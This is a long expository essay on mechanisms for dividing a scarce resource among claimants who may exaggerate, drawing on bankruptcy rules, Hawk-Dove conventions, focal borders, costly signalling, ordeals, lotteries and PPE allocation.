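With more than two claimants, no rule can reward every extra unit equally. Suppose three people share an estate of 90. If each claims all 90, they get 30 each on average, or a third of a unit per unit claimed, so some claimed unit must earn a third or less. If each claims 45, they still get 30 each on average, which is now two-thirds of a unit per unit claimed, so some claimed unit must earn at least two-thirds. For N claimants, the same argument shows that a truthful rule needs t to be at most 1/N and f to be at least 1 − 1/N.

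A rule called TAL-1/N works for every pair of costs within these bounds, so no other rule in the class that Zumer and colleagues consider can tolerate a wider range. It belongs to a family that Moreno-Ternero and Villar built around another rule from the Talmud. As long as nobody claims more than the estate, it amounts to equal losses with a guaranteed minimum:

award = max(c_i / N, c_i − β)

If three people claim 90, 60 and 30 from an estate of 90, the plain equal-losses rule gives them 60, 30 and nothing. TAL-1/N guarantees the smallest claimant a third of its claim, so the awards become 55, 25 and 10. Each unit the smallest claimant proves now earns it a third of a unit, so honest proof is worthwhile if proving a unit costs less than that.

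For two claimants, TAL-1/N is the same as the contested garment rule, and no other rule in the class does as well. For three or more claimants, no other rule in TAL-1/N's family does as well, but it is not known whether a rule outside the family does.

Even under the rule that gives a court the most room, the range of workable costs shrinks quickly as claimants are added. With ten claimants, honest proof must cost at most 0.1 per unit and false claims at least 0.9. A court that demands more evidence to deter liars usually makes honest claims more expensive as well, so it may struggle to keep the two costs that far apart.

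In the example with debts of 70 and 50, the creditors also spend 36 of the 100 on proving true claims. Zumer and colleagues show that TAL-1/N keeps this loss as small as possible while keeping claims honest, because it needs the weakest deterrent and a weaker deterrent tends to make honest proof cheaper. The costs make the awards reflect the debts, but in this example they leave both creditors worse off. The creditors net 39 and 25, whereas if claims had been free, each would have claimed 100 and received 50.

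Honest claims raise the total value more when a unit is worth more to one agent than to another. In the running example, they raise it from 84 to 90. Proving 90 units of need would be worthwhile only if it used up less value than this gain of 6, or about 0.07 per unit.

The theorem does not cover this example directly, since it assumes that the true entitlements exceed the estate. When they fit within the estate, each extra unit claimed wins a unit of the slack under any rule. This makes deterrence harder when the claims are for money, because the false-claim cost f has to be at least 1. Deterring A and B is easier, since an unneeded unit is worth only 0.2 to them. If each expects the other to be honest, an f just above 0.2 is enough to stop both from exaggerating. But if A expects B to claim 100, over-claiming wins units that A really needs, and an f that small no longer deters A.

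### Agents that want a certain amount and no more

The incentive to exaggerate would largely disappear if agents could have too much of what they claim. *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) gives the example of a group dividing a fixed amount of work, with everyone paid in proportion to the work they do. Each person has an ideal share and likes a share less the further it is above or below that ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

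Sprumont studied the uniform rule for this problem. If people together want more than there is, the rule uses the same formula as equal awards, so everyone gets what they want up to a common cap. If they want less than there is, everyone gets what they want or a common minimum, whichever is larger, with the minimum set so that nothing is left over.

Under this rule honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning no one can do better by lying, whatever the others declare. Suppose A wants exactly 80 units and B exactly 40. The cap is then 60, so A gets 60 and B gets the 40 it wants. If A claimed 100, the cap would still be 60. If A claimed 50, the claims would total less than the 100 available and both would get 50, which is further from what A wants. B already gets its ideal amount, so it has nothing to gain by lying.

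Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only one that meets three tests: honesty is each claimant's best strategy whatever the others claim, the division is efficient (no other would bring everyone closer to what they want), and the result doesn't depend on who the claimants are. Other simple rules each fail one of these tests. The proportional rule rewards lying. Equal division gives nobody a reason to lie, but it forces the same amount on people who want different amounts. A queue, in which each person in turn takes what they want from what remains, is efficient and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it favours whoever is first.

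In the running example, even unneeded units are worth 0.2 each, so both agents most prefer to have all 100. Sprumont's theorem still applies, because a peak may lie anywhere up to the whole stock. It guarantees that agents will truthfully declare what they want, so both declare 100 and get 50 each. But the standard for a warranted claim was need, and the uniform rule gives B no reason to reveal that it needs only 30.

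B can easily see that it gains by exaggerating. Under equal awards, it gets 30 if it claims 30, and at least 50 if it claims 100, whatever A does. Researchers have studied rules that need only prevent obvious lies, such as a lie whose worst possible result is better than the worst result of honesty. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) shows that, for single-peaked preferences, the uniform rule is again the only one that meets this weaker standard together with efficiency and two further conditions. If the aim is to learn B's need, its exaggeration would count as obvious even by this standard.

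The theorem would apply to need if the example were changed slightly so that each agent had to pay 0.25 for every unit awarded to it. A needed unit would still be worth 0.75 after the charge, but an unneeded one would leave the agent 0.05 worse off. A's ideal amount would then be 60 and B's would be 30, and under equal awards neither could gain by declaring anything else. Resale could undermine this result. If B expected to sell its surplus to A for 0.6 a unit, as it did in the earlier bargain, the charge would have to be higher than 0.6.

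Even agents that can have too much may not have preferences with a single peak. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) points out that assuming a single peak rules out thresholds and economies of scale. For instance, an agent might have a use for 60 units of computing time on a large job or 20 on a small one, and have to pay for any time it leaves idle. If it expected a cap of 50, it might claim 20 and run the small job, which would understate the 60 it most wanted.

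### Protecting modest claimants

Under most of these rules, an honest agent gets less when others exaggerate. Lengyel (2025), in *Efficient Defection*, proposes overage-proportional rationing to prevent this. Each agent i has an entitlement, L_i, and any agent that claims no more than its entitlement gets exactly what it claimed, whatever the others do. Lengyel calls this guarantee "no-sucker-loss".

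Agents that claim more than their entitlement always get the entitlement, and can get more only from what others leave unclaimed. If the unclaimed units can't cover all the excess, these agents share them in proportion to how far each claim exceeds the entitlement.

Suppose agents A, B and C are entitled to 40, 30 and 30 units. C claims only 18, leaving 12 units unclaimed. A claims 60 and B claims 70, which exceed their entitlements by 20 and 40. The 12 units are divided in proportion to these excesses, so A gets 4 more units and B gets 8 more. The final awards are 44 for A, 38 for B and 18 for C.

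If A and B have entitlements equal to their needs, 60 and 30, and A claims 100 while B honestly claims 30, A still gets 60 and B gets 30. The awards are the same if both claim 100, because neither has left anything for the other to take. Claiming the maximum is still a dominant strategy under this rule, since an agent can't lose by it and gains if someone else leaves units unclaimed. Over-claiming becomes harmless because the awards no longer depend on it.

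Lengyel also shows that once everyone is claiming the maximum, no group can gain by coordinating, because if some members claimed less, part of what they gave up would go to outsiders. The rule can be wasteful in other situations, though, because if agents leave more units unclaimed than others ask for, the remainder goes unused.

Overage-proportional rationing takes entitlements as given, so it can protect a boundary only after someone has established it. Lengyel treats entitlements as public information, which suits the intended use, carbon rationing, where a government issues the allowances and knows how many each party holds. Under self-declaration, the entitlement is what the administrator hoped to learn from the agents. If B could declare its own entitlement, it would declare 100, and so would A. The administrator would then need another rule to reconcile the declared entitlements,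 and the incentive to over-claim would return.

An administrator who knows nothing about the agents could give each of them an entitlement of 50. With two agents, Lengyel's rule then gives the same awards as the equal awards rule for every pair of claims. If B claimed 30 units, it would be sure to get them, and A would get the 60 it needs. But B would claim 50 instead, because the extra 20 units, though it hardly needs them, are worth 4 to it in total.

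## Conventions that limit claims without an authority

Every division rule needs somebody to collect the claims and apply the formula. Animals, neighbours and states often have nobody to do this, yet they fight over far less than they could. Much of this peace rests on conventions, patterns of behaviour that each party has reason to follow as long as the others do.

### Who yields

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk-Dove game in 1973 to explain why animals so often settle disputes without serious fighting. Two animals want the same prize, worth V to either. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove signals that it wants the prize but retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser is injured and loses C. Two Doves share the prize, or each gets it half the time.

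The table gives the average payoff to the animal in the left-hand column, first as a formula and then for a prize of 10 and an injury of 30.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C) / 2 = −10 | V = 10 |
| Dove | 0 | V / 2 = 5 |

If an injury did less harm than the prize was worth, every animal would do best to play Hawk. When an injury subtracts 30, an animal does better by playing the opposite of what the others play. The population settles with a third of the animals (V/C) playing Hawk and an average payoff of 3.3.

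They can do better by playing Hawk if they were there first and Dove if they were not. Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its encounters. If everyone follows this convention, nobody fights and the average payoff is 5. An animal that always plays Hawk gets 10 as an owner but −10 as an intruder, for an average of 0. One that always plays Dove averages 2.5. Neither gains by breaking the convention. The same is true whenever the harm from a fight, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V, because an intruder who attacks then gets (V − C)/2, which is below zero.

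The opposite convention, in which the owner retreats and the intruder takes over, is just as stable in this game. Morrell and Kokko (2005), in *Bridging the gap between mechanistic and adaptive explanations of territory formation*, call such behaviour paradoxical and note that it repeatedly appears in models but is rare in nature.

The game fixes the size of the prize, so it determines who yields but not how much the owner may claim. Suppose that in the running example the owner can choose. A reached the stock first, claims part of it and leaves the rest to B. B can accept this or fight A for everything A holds, with even odds and an injury that reduces the loser's value by 20. If A claims 70 units, B has the 30 it needs and would gain only 14 by winning, so it accepts. If A claims all 100, B would gain 44 by winning and should fight. The largest claim B will accept is 76 units, which leaves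 B 6 short of its need and brings the total value to 87.2.

So the ownership convention does limit claims, but the limit depends on how much harm a fight would do and only indirectly on what anyone needs. An owner can over-claim more without provoking a fight when the fight would be more harmful. If an injury meant a loss of 44 or more, B would let A keep the whole stock, and total value would fall to 68.

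### How neighbours divide space

Animals that share a habitat usually don't fight for everything a neighbour has. They push at the edges. Morrell and Kokko simulated ten animals of equal strength arriving at random places on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Each gradually spreads into the squares around it, and any two that use the same square fight there. In most of the simulations, 80% of fights end in a draw. What an animal does next depends on its strategy:

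- A cautious animal uses a square less after any fight there, even one it won.
- A common-sense animal uses it more after a win and less after a loss or a draw.
- A daring animal uses it less only after a loss.

The ten animals had the most space to themselves and the highest average fitness when all were cautious. When all were daring, their ranges overlapped and none had exclusive space. If fights did very little harm, a daring animal among cautious ones could do at least as well as they did, so daring behaviour could spread. When Morrell and Kokko made fights ten times as harmful, it no longer could.

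Crowding also affected which strategies could resist invasion. When fights carried a small penalty and there were five animals on the grid, the cautious strategy resisted both others. With ten animals it resisted neither, and with fifteen even a common-sense population could be invaded by daring animals. Giving way is worthwhile only if there is empty space to move into. Morrell and Kokko cite observations of young salmon and related fish, which defend territories at low densities and share space at high ones, but they also mention a funnel-web spider whose territorial behaviour doesn't seem to change with crowding.

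These animals don't declare their boundaries, and no rule sets how much territory each can hold. Boundaries form where each animal has learned that going further brings fights. The resulting territories are orderly, but some are much smaller than others, even though the animals are identical and all the squares are equally good.

The simulations also suggest why owners rarely give way to intruders. Morrell and Kokko's paradoxical animal does the opposite of a common-sense one: it retreats after a win and presses on after a loss or a draw. If most fights end in a draw, it keeps returning to squares that others are using and never gets any exclusive space. When only 20% of fights end in a draw, the difference between the two kinds of animal largely disappears.

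Animals can avoid some of these fights by using a visible landmark as a border. Morrell and Kokko report that Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams (2003) studied two neighbours dividing a strip of land and found that this convention can be stable even if it leaves one neighbour with a much smaller territory. That neighbour accepts less space because the harm from fighting for a fairer border would outweigh the benefit of the extra space. When Morrell and Kokko wrote, it was not known whether the convention still works with many neighbours in two dimensions.

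People adopt ownership conventions too, at least when fighting is a serious problem. In *The territorial foundations of human property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had participants control figures in a virtual world, where they could gather food worth real money and fight over it. When the food grew in patches, the figure that reached a patch first was more likely to win a dispute over it. When the food was spread evenly, severe fights were rare and no such convention appeared. This is good evidence that people can arrive at a rule about who yields without an authority to impose it. But the designers put the food in separate patches, so participants had little need to work out where one holding ended and the next began.

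### Lines worth defending

A landmark works as a border because both neighbours can see it and each expects the other to use it. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point, and a boundary chosen this way is a focal line. The economist David Friedman uses the idea to explain rights in *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010), where he sets aside morality and law and describes a right as a fact about behaviour. In this sense, I have a right not to be robbed if robbing me would have consequences that make you unlikely to do it.

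These consequences can arise without a government. Friedman points out that birds and fish held territories long before governments existed. In medieval Iceland, courts gave judgments but had no officials to enforce them, so the winner and his relatives had to do it themselves. In both cases, the owner is committed to defending the claim even if that means losing far more than is immediately at stake.

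Friedman gives a suburban example in a later essay. Your neighbour announces that he will throw his rubbish over your fence every week unless you pay him 5 dollars. Clearing it up would take 10 or 20 dollars' worth of your time, and getting the authorities to act would cost even more. Friedman predicts that you will refuse and, if necessary, spend more than 20 dollars a week to stop him, because paying would invite further demands.

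The neighbour could try to commit himself just as firmly to collecting his 5 dollars, but Friedman argues that you wouldn't believe him. Paying nothing is a unique outcome that you both recognise, while 5 dollars doesn't stand out from 4 or 6. The same reasoning makes some over-claims hard to defend. If A insists on 75 units, B can reasonably doubt that A would fight rather than accept 74.

But the line that stands out may not meet people's needs. In Friedman's example, two bank robbers have to divide their loot before the police arrive. Each thinks he did more than half the work, but they split the money equally because no other division is obvious to both. If A and B also split equally, they would get 50 units each and a total value of 84, the same result as unrestrained over-claiming. If both knew that A had long used 60 units and B 30, past use might stand out instead, and total value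 would then be 90.

What stands out also depends on how people think. Friedman imagines robbers who measure everything in happiness and believe that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. They would split the happiness equally, so the robber with twice the wealth would get two-thirds of the money. A claimant who can influence which measure people use can therefore get a larger share without asking for more than half.

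Commitments must also be consistent with one another to keep the peace. If two people are each prepared to fight for the same object, their determination makes things worse. Friedman argues in the Cato Unbound essay that claims to be left alone seldom clash in this way. You can control your body and I can control mine, and it takes some effort for either of us to interfere with the other. An open-ended claim, such as a right to have others provide me with some outcome, almost inevitably conflicts with what they claim for themselves.

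The argument is convincing for bodies, which don't overlap, but much weaker for a shared resource. A and B can each ask only to be left alone with their own water and still claim a combined 200 units when only 100 exist. Friedman's account of the Falklands War has a similar difficulty. He notes that Britain could have given every islander enough money to live on for life for much less than it spent retaking the islands. In his account, Britain fought because "defend our boundaries" was a focal commitment and "defend our boundaries except when Argentina invades the Falklands" was not. But Argentina also regarded the islands as its own, so it could make the same commitment.

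### Borders between states

No higher authority can reliably settle borders between states, so their claims offer a test of these ideas. If focal lines matter, states should often claim land along lines that people already know. Abramson and Carter (2016), in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, mapped borders from between the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and the start of the French Revolution in 1789. They compared these with where states made claims after the Congress of Vienna in 1815 and found that the old borders drove new claims.

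Abramson and Carter find support for the explanation that old borders go on shaping how people coordinate, which gives leaders a reason to claim territory along them. A simple alternative would be that land near old borders is worth having, perhaps because it has natural resources or is easy to defend. The online appendix to *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* reports very similar results when the analysis compares pairs of states instead of squares on a map grid.

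An old border limits a claim, since a state that invokes it has little basis for claiming land beyond it. But an old border can also prompt a claim that nobody would otherwise have made, and where borders have moved several times, a state can choose the one that gives it the most land.

Fear of retaliation might restrain states as well. A state that challenges one border may encourage its other neighbours to challenge their borders with it, so states with a lot to lose should be reluctant to start. Political scientists call this Pandora's box logic and often use it to explain why African states mostly kept their colonial borders after independence.

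Records from 1816 to 2001 of claims between states that share a land border give this idea only partial support. In sub-Saharan Africa, the chance that a state would start a claim against a given neighbour was about 0.6% a year. That chance was about 0.16 percentage points, or roughly a quarter, lower for each additional neighbour. It was about a third lower if the additional neighbour was as powerful as the would-be claimant and had a ruling ethnic group that also lived on the claimant's side of the border. In Asia, the chance was about a quarter lower for an additional neighbour of equal power. But exposure to other states' claims did not restrain states in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa. In the Americas, states have disputed more than 80% of borders at some point.

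The conditions for mutual restraint are demanding. Suppose a state could gain land worth 6 a year by making a claim, but would lose land worth 10 a year to others' retaliatory claims from the next year on. It holds back only if it values next year's income at least 60% as much as this year's. If it stood to lose less than 6 a year, it would make the claim however patient it was.

Restraint requires that every state that wants more land also be exposed to another state's claim. If A wants land from B, B from C, and C from A, all three may leave their borders alone. If B wants nothing from C, then C has nothing to lose and will claim A's land anyway, so A has no reason to spare B. Even when the conditions for restraint hold, it is also stable for every state to make its claim, because a state that expects the others to make theirs does best to make its own.

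Restraint also requires everyone to know where the existing line is. Latin American states largely agreed to keep the borders they had inherited from colonial rule, but they still fought over where those borders were, because the colonial powers had often left them unclear. A state could build a fort or open a customs house near an unclear border, believing the land was its own, and its neighbour could see this as an invasion.

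### Would every civilisation condemn stealing?

Critch, whose account of boundaries began with living systems, has since argued for a much broader agreement than any between states. In 2026, he considered whether intelligent beings from very different civilisations would call stealing good or bad if they all tried to give the same answer without consulting each other. He argues that the most common answer would be "bad".

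Stealing here means, roughly, taking something out of another's boundary without permission. Critch argues that for any civilisation to last, its parts must be able to count on a supply of resources, or they will use much of what they have to guard it. Similarly, the chemical pathways in a simple cell must not interfere with each other too much, and computer programs crash if they ignore how memory has been allocated. It is hard to make an equally simple case for a civilisation in which stealing is good. Beings trying to match each other's answers would notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the focal answer.

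Critch means only that if an action involves stealing, that counts against it, and other considerations may still outweigh this. He also distinguishes recognising a norm from following it, so a civilisation of thieves could still know what the common answer would be.

Commenters questioned how widely the argument applies. One suggested that a conquering civilisation would find the question unnatural because it lumps together stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders. Its focal answers might be that the first is bad and the second good. Critch replied that groups are members of a larger system, in which stealing does the same damage. The commenter found this plausible but pointed out that laws are harder to enforce between groups than within them.

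Another commenter said that they regularly shut down AI coding agents and take back their computing resources, and that a civilisation of such agents, all serving one central intelligence, might regard asking permission as wasteful or never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch replied that it would be strange to call something an agent in its own right if someone steps in after most of the words it produces, and that the boundary should go around the larger system. A third participant thought that the coding agents currently have no resource boundaries, so nobody can steal from them. Both replies protect the norm by deciding where the boundary lies, but the norm doesn't specify how to decide that.

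Critch says that his argument doesn't depend on any particular system of property, because even a society that shares everything needs stable expectations about who may use what. This makes the norm against stealing very general, but it also means that people can agree on the norm without agreeing on any boundary. If A and B each claim 60 of the 100 units, their claims overlap by 20 units. Each can accuse the other of stealing those 20 while sincerely agreeing that stealing is bad.

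Even a focal answer to where the line lies may differ between people. Critch illustrates focal points with two people who must meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place, and he expects them to choose the Eiffel Tower. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame.

### Computing a common line from what everyone declares

A group that needs one shared boundary, such as how close a stranger may stand, can calculate it from its members' declarations instead of looking for an obvious one. The essayist Duncan Sabien has suggested that social norms tend to sit near the 90th percentile of sensitivity. A norm at that level protects about nine people in ten without their having to ask, while the most sensitive tenth have to ask for more protection.

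Suppose ten people want strangers to stay at least this far away, in centimetres: 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 80, 100 and 200. If the norm were the average of the distances they declare, honest declarations would set it at 76.5. The person who wants 200 could raise the norm to 200 by declaring 1,435, which would give others reason to understate their own wishes.

If the norm is instead the ninth-lowest declaration, it is 100, and nobody can bring it closer to what they want by lying. The person who wants 200 can declare 500 or 5,000 without changing the norm, because all that matters is whether a declaration is above or below 100. Declaring less than 100 would lower the norm, which this person doesn't want. Someone who wants 60 can't lower the norm by declaring less, and declaring 300 would raise it to 200.

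*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) proves a general result of this kind for single-peaked preferences, such as those in Sprumont's division problem. It covers rules that use only each person's declared favourite point, treat everyone alike and never choose a point that everybody would like to move in the same direction. Such a rule gives nobody a reason to lie if and only if it takes the median of the n declarations and n − 1 fixed numbers that somebody chose in advance. With ten people, this median is the 90th percentile of the declarations if eight of the nine fixed numbers are at the top of the scale and one is at the bottom.

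The theorem is less useful for a boundary between two agents. Suppose the line between A and B is the number of units that A gets. Since extra units always have some value, A most wants the line at 100 and B most wants it at 0. The line is set at the median of these two declarations and one fixed number, which is always the fixed number. If that number is 50, each agent gets 50 units. If it is 60, A gets 60 and B gets 40, which covers both needs and brings total value to 92. Neither agent gains by lying, but their honest declarations don't affect the line, so whoever chose the fixed number decides where it goes.

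Even for a norm that everyone shares, a percentile rule protects against false declarations by real participants but not against invented participants. The person who wants 200 centimetres could invent one more participant who also declares 200. With eleven declarations, the 90th percentile would be the tenth-lowest, and the norm would jump from 100 to 200. If the group used the median instead, the same person would have to invent nine participants to get that result. A high percentile protects sensitive people better than a median does, but a few false identities are enough to control the norm.

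## Costly signals: making false claims not worth their price

A false declaration takes no more effort than a true one, so someone can move a norm by inventing extra participants, and an agent can claim water it has no use for. If every claim used up something valuable, agents might make only the claims that mattered to them.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed this idea for employers who can't see how productive an applicant is. As Kurlat and Scheuer summarise the model, education is pure waste, but it costs less productive workers more. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe to be productive and 1 to everyone else, and each year of education costs a productive worker 0.25 and a less productive one 0.5. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with three years of education, a productive worker will spend 0.75 to gain 1, but a less productive worker won't spend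 1.5 for the same gain. Any requirement between two and four years separates the groups, because everybody would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

If a year of education cost everyone the same, no education requirement could separate the two groups, because both value the higher wage equally. A signal separates true claims from false ones only if it costs false claimants more or benefits them less.

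Even a signal that works can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are productive and employers can't tell which, competition would push all wages to the average of 1.5. With the three-year requirement, productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education, and the others get 1. The signal is worthwhile only if somebody can use the information, for instance to match people with jobs that suit them. The information is also useful for dividing a scarce resource, since the same unit is worth more to an agent that needs it.

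### What honesty costs A and B

Suppose that in the running example, claiming a unit wastes 0.3, such as through time spent in a queue. Claiming a needed unit then brings a net gain of 0.7, while claiming an unneeded one, worth only 0.2, loses at least 0.1. If A claims 60 and B claims 30, neither can do better by changing its claim. Mutual over-claiming can't last, because neither agent will accept a loss on units beyond its need. The awards then total at most 90, so the agents have no reason to compete for units.

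The waste comes to 0.3 × 90 = 27, so only 63 of the 90 remains. When over-claiming was free, the total was 84.

Reducing the waste doesn't make the scheme worthwhile. To deter exaggeration, the cost has to exceed 0.2 per unit, and at that level honest claims still waste 18 and leave 72. A ends up with 48 and B with 24, compared with 50 and 34 when claims were free. Both would therefore prefer free claims, even A, which lost out from B's exaggeration.

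A smaller cost no longer keeps claims honest. At 0.1 per unit claimed under the proportional rule, A claims 72 units and B claims 48, and they receive 60 and 40. Those units are worth 92 in total, but the cost of claiming wastes 12, leaving 80.

The cost does more damage than the over-claiming it prevents, because free over-claiming misallocates only 10 units, while the cost is wasted on every unit that anyone honestly needs. Larger differences in need would reverse the result. If A needed 80 units and B needed 10, free over-claiming would still give each 50, for a total value of 68, while a cost just above 0.2 would leave 72. The two schemes break even when A needs 75 and B needs 15.

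The result would also change if the cost fell mainly on false claims. If proving a needed unit used up 0.02 and claiming an unneeded one used up 0.3, honest claims would leave 88.2. (A fee paid to someone else would also avoid most of the loss, since it moves value instead of destroying it.)

### Do honest signals have to be wasteful?

Biologists have argued for decades about whether an honest animal must handicap itself to be believed. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the idea to Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in 1975 that elaborate male ornaments are handicaps that demonstrate genetic quality. A large train makes it harder for a peacock to survive, so only a strong male can carry one. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, the idea remained contested until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and concluded that any trait that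 signals quality must be a handicap.

Similar reasoning applies to signals of need. In John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, a child can signal its need with a single costly act. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* reports his finding that completely honest signalling is stable only if the act is relatively costly for the child.

Penn and Számadó consider the handicap principle mistaken. With two other colleagues, they developed a general model to show why. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, start from the benefit B that a signaller gets from an amount z of some resource. They then add a trade-off T, which covers everything else that signalling does to the signaller's fitness. Signalling is honest if, once T is included, the signaller does best by asking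 for exactly the amount ẑ that the receiver wants to give. Near that amount, T must have the form

T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

with ε above zero. The second term cancels the gain from asking for slightly more. The third makes the honest request better than its neighbours. D is what signalling does to an honest signaller, and it can take any value. An honest signaller may therefore pay a lot, pay nothing or even benefit from the signal itself.

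In the running example, suppose an agent loses 0.3 for each unneeded unit it claims and nothing for each needed one. Both agents then claim honestly and together keep the full value of 90. If each also lost 5 whatever it claimed, neither would change its claim, and the total would fall to 80.

Part of the dispute is about how to read Grafen's model. According to Számadó and colleagues, honesty in that model depends on how much more fitness a weaker animal loses by strengthening its signal, not on the total a strong animal loses. This is close to Spence's condition. Anyone designing a scheme still faces the court's problem of making false claims bring greater losses without knowing which claims are false.

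### When lying has a cost of its own

A liar may already have to falsify records, risk a penalty or feel uncomfortable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds drawbacks like these to Crawford and Sobel's model of communication. In the resulting model, the speaker still almost always claims more than it would if the listener knew the truth.

To see why, suppose A or B incurs a cost of 0.005d² for exaggerating by d units. A small lie costs almost nothing, but each further unit adds more to the cost than the last. The 20th unit adds about 0.2, which is what an unneeded unit is worth.

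If the administrator expects every claim to be 20 units too high, it will subtract 20. A then has to claim 80 to get the 60 it needs, and B has to claim 50 to get 30. Neither would exaggerate by another unit, because it would lose slightly more than it gained, or claim less, because it would lose units it needs. The exaggeration misleads nobody, but each agent loses 2 by it. The total value is 86, a little better than the 84 from free claims.

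A ceiling on claims limits this decoding, as it does with credulous listeners. Agents with the greatest needs all claim the maximum, so the administrator can't tell them apart. Kartik finds some of this bunching at the top no matter how costly lying is.

The two agents exaggerate because small lies carry almost no penalty. If the first unit of exaggeration carried a penalty of 0.3, neither agent would exaggerate at all. So we should expect everyone to exaggerate a little under a scheme that punishes only gross exaggeration.

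### Making people queue for aid

Governments sometimes make applicants for aid do manual labour or wait in line, hoping that people who don't need the aid will stay away. Economists call such a requirement an ordeal. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, tested a mild one in 400 Indonesian villages. The programme, called PKH, aimed to reach roughly the poorest 5% of households and paid recipients about $130 a year for up to six years.

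Officials can't easily observe how much a household consumes, so they estimate it from about 30 questions on its home, possessions and members. This test is so rough that even the poorest households rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, while some with over twice the target level of consumption had a 5–10% chance.

The researchers randomly divided the villages into two groups. In one, officials followed their usual procedure of listing likely households, interviewing them at home and enrolling those that passed. In the other, households had to travel to a registration site, wait in line and take the same test there. Officials then visited most of those that passed and repeated the test at home. About a third of the households they visited failed the second time, but the test was so noisy that this doesn't show they had lied. On average, applying cost a household about $1.70 in time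 and travel.

Poorer households were much more likely to apply. The share applying was 61% at the 5th percentile of consumption, 39% at the median and 10% at the 95th. Among the poorest 5%, 16% received aid in the application villages, compared with 7% under the usual procedure. In the richer half of the population, the shares were 1% and 2.5%, respectively.

Recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less on average than recipients elsewhere. That estimate falls to 11%, and is no longer statistically significant, when villages are compared only with others in the same area. A larger survey of recipients gives 18–19% with or without that restriction. Even with this improvement, 84% of the poorest group received nothing.

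The researchers found no sign that a harder ordeal improved the selection. They randomly placed some registration sites about 0.3 kilometres from people's homes and others about 1.8 kilometres away. Fewer people applied at the distant sites, but distance didn't appear to put off the rich more than the poor. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

Alatas and colleagues modeled the decision to apply to find out why such a small burden had worked. Richer households expected to fail the test. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6% chance of getting benefits if it applied, so even a small burden could deter it. In a simulation where everyone expected the same chance of success, the link between consumption and applying almost disappeared.

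The test had already made a false claim worth little, so the ordeal only had to outweigh the value that remained. Nobody checks the claims of A and B, so in their case the waste has to outweigh the full value of an unneeded unit. Many households also didn't know exactly how the test worked, which helped. If all households had known, the simulation suggests that recipients' average consumption would have been about 5% higher, because more of the richer households likely to pass would have applied.

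For the same budget, the application system reduced the poverty gap (how far households fall below the poverty line) by 29–41% more than the usual procedure, after accounting for the time and money applicants spent. But households could only choose whether to apply, so the experiment can't show whether an ordeal would stop people from exaggerating how much they need.

### Drawing lots to make effort pointless

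Claimants can often choose how much effort to put into looking deserving. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, cite firms that use shell companies to appear to have more capacity and researchers who inflate the promise of their projects. In their model, a planner has fewer identical items than claimants, and each claimant signals how deserving it is. An honest signal takes no effort, and each unit of exaggeration takes a fixed amount. The planner wants the items to go to the most deserving but also cares about the claimants' welfare, which wasted effort reduces.

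In one example, two claimants compete for a single item worth 1 to either. Each claimant's deservingness lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that a rival's is below x is x². Inflating a signal by 0.01 costs 0.01. Suppose the planner always picks the higher signal and the rival is honest. For a claimant at 0.4, inflating by 0.01 would raise the chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points, which is worth 0.008, less than the cost. A claimant at 0.7 would gain about 1.4 points, worth 0.014, so it would inflate.

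The best rule in this example divides signals into three ranges. In the low range, nobody is tempted to inflate, so the planner picks the higher signal. If both signals fall in the middle range, the planner holds a lottery that favours the higher one, but so slightly that inflating isn't worth the effort. In the top range, the planner again picks the higher signal and accepts the wasted effort. The lottery reduces effort there too, because the top claimants no longer have to outdo inflated signals from the middle range.

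Li and Qiu prove that a lottery that removes only part of the effort is never best. Wherever honest ranking would tempt people to inflate their claims, the planner should either remove the temptation completely or rank claimants strictly and accept the effort.

In a large programme that serves a fixed share of applicants, such as public housing, the lottery should be among applicants near the cutoff, because those just below it have the most to gain from exaggerating slightly and are almost as deserving as those just above. If there is only one item and a huge number of claimants, most have too little chance of winning to bother exaggerating. The best rule then picks the highest signal almost everywhere, but still uses a lottery among the few strongest candidates. Without that lottery, the planner does worse by a proportion that doesn't vanish as the number of claimants grows.

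To set these ranges, the planner has to know how deservingness varies in the population and what inflating a signal costs. The model also assumes that this cost is the same for everyone. If some claimants could inflate their signals at lower cost, a lottery designed to discourage the others might not discourage them. Li and Qiu leave open whether lotteries would still be best then.

### Giving claimants more than they can use

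A planner can also deter exaggeration by sacrificing some of the resource itself. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) was partly motivated by the COVID-19 pandemic. The nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on healthcare facilities to state their own needs. The US Government Accountability Office raised concerns that states might have requested more supplies than they needed.

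In the model, a planner with a limited stock visits claimants one after another. Each unit a claimant needs is worth 1 to it, and each surplus unit harms it by α, perhaps because the surplus must be stored. The planner decides in advance which amounts it may hand out. Salamat and colleagues show that a rule keeps claimants truthful exactly when it gives each one whichever of these amounts best suits its reported need.

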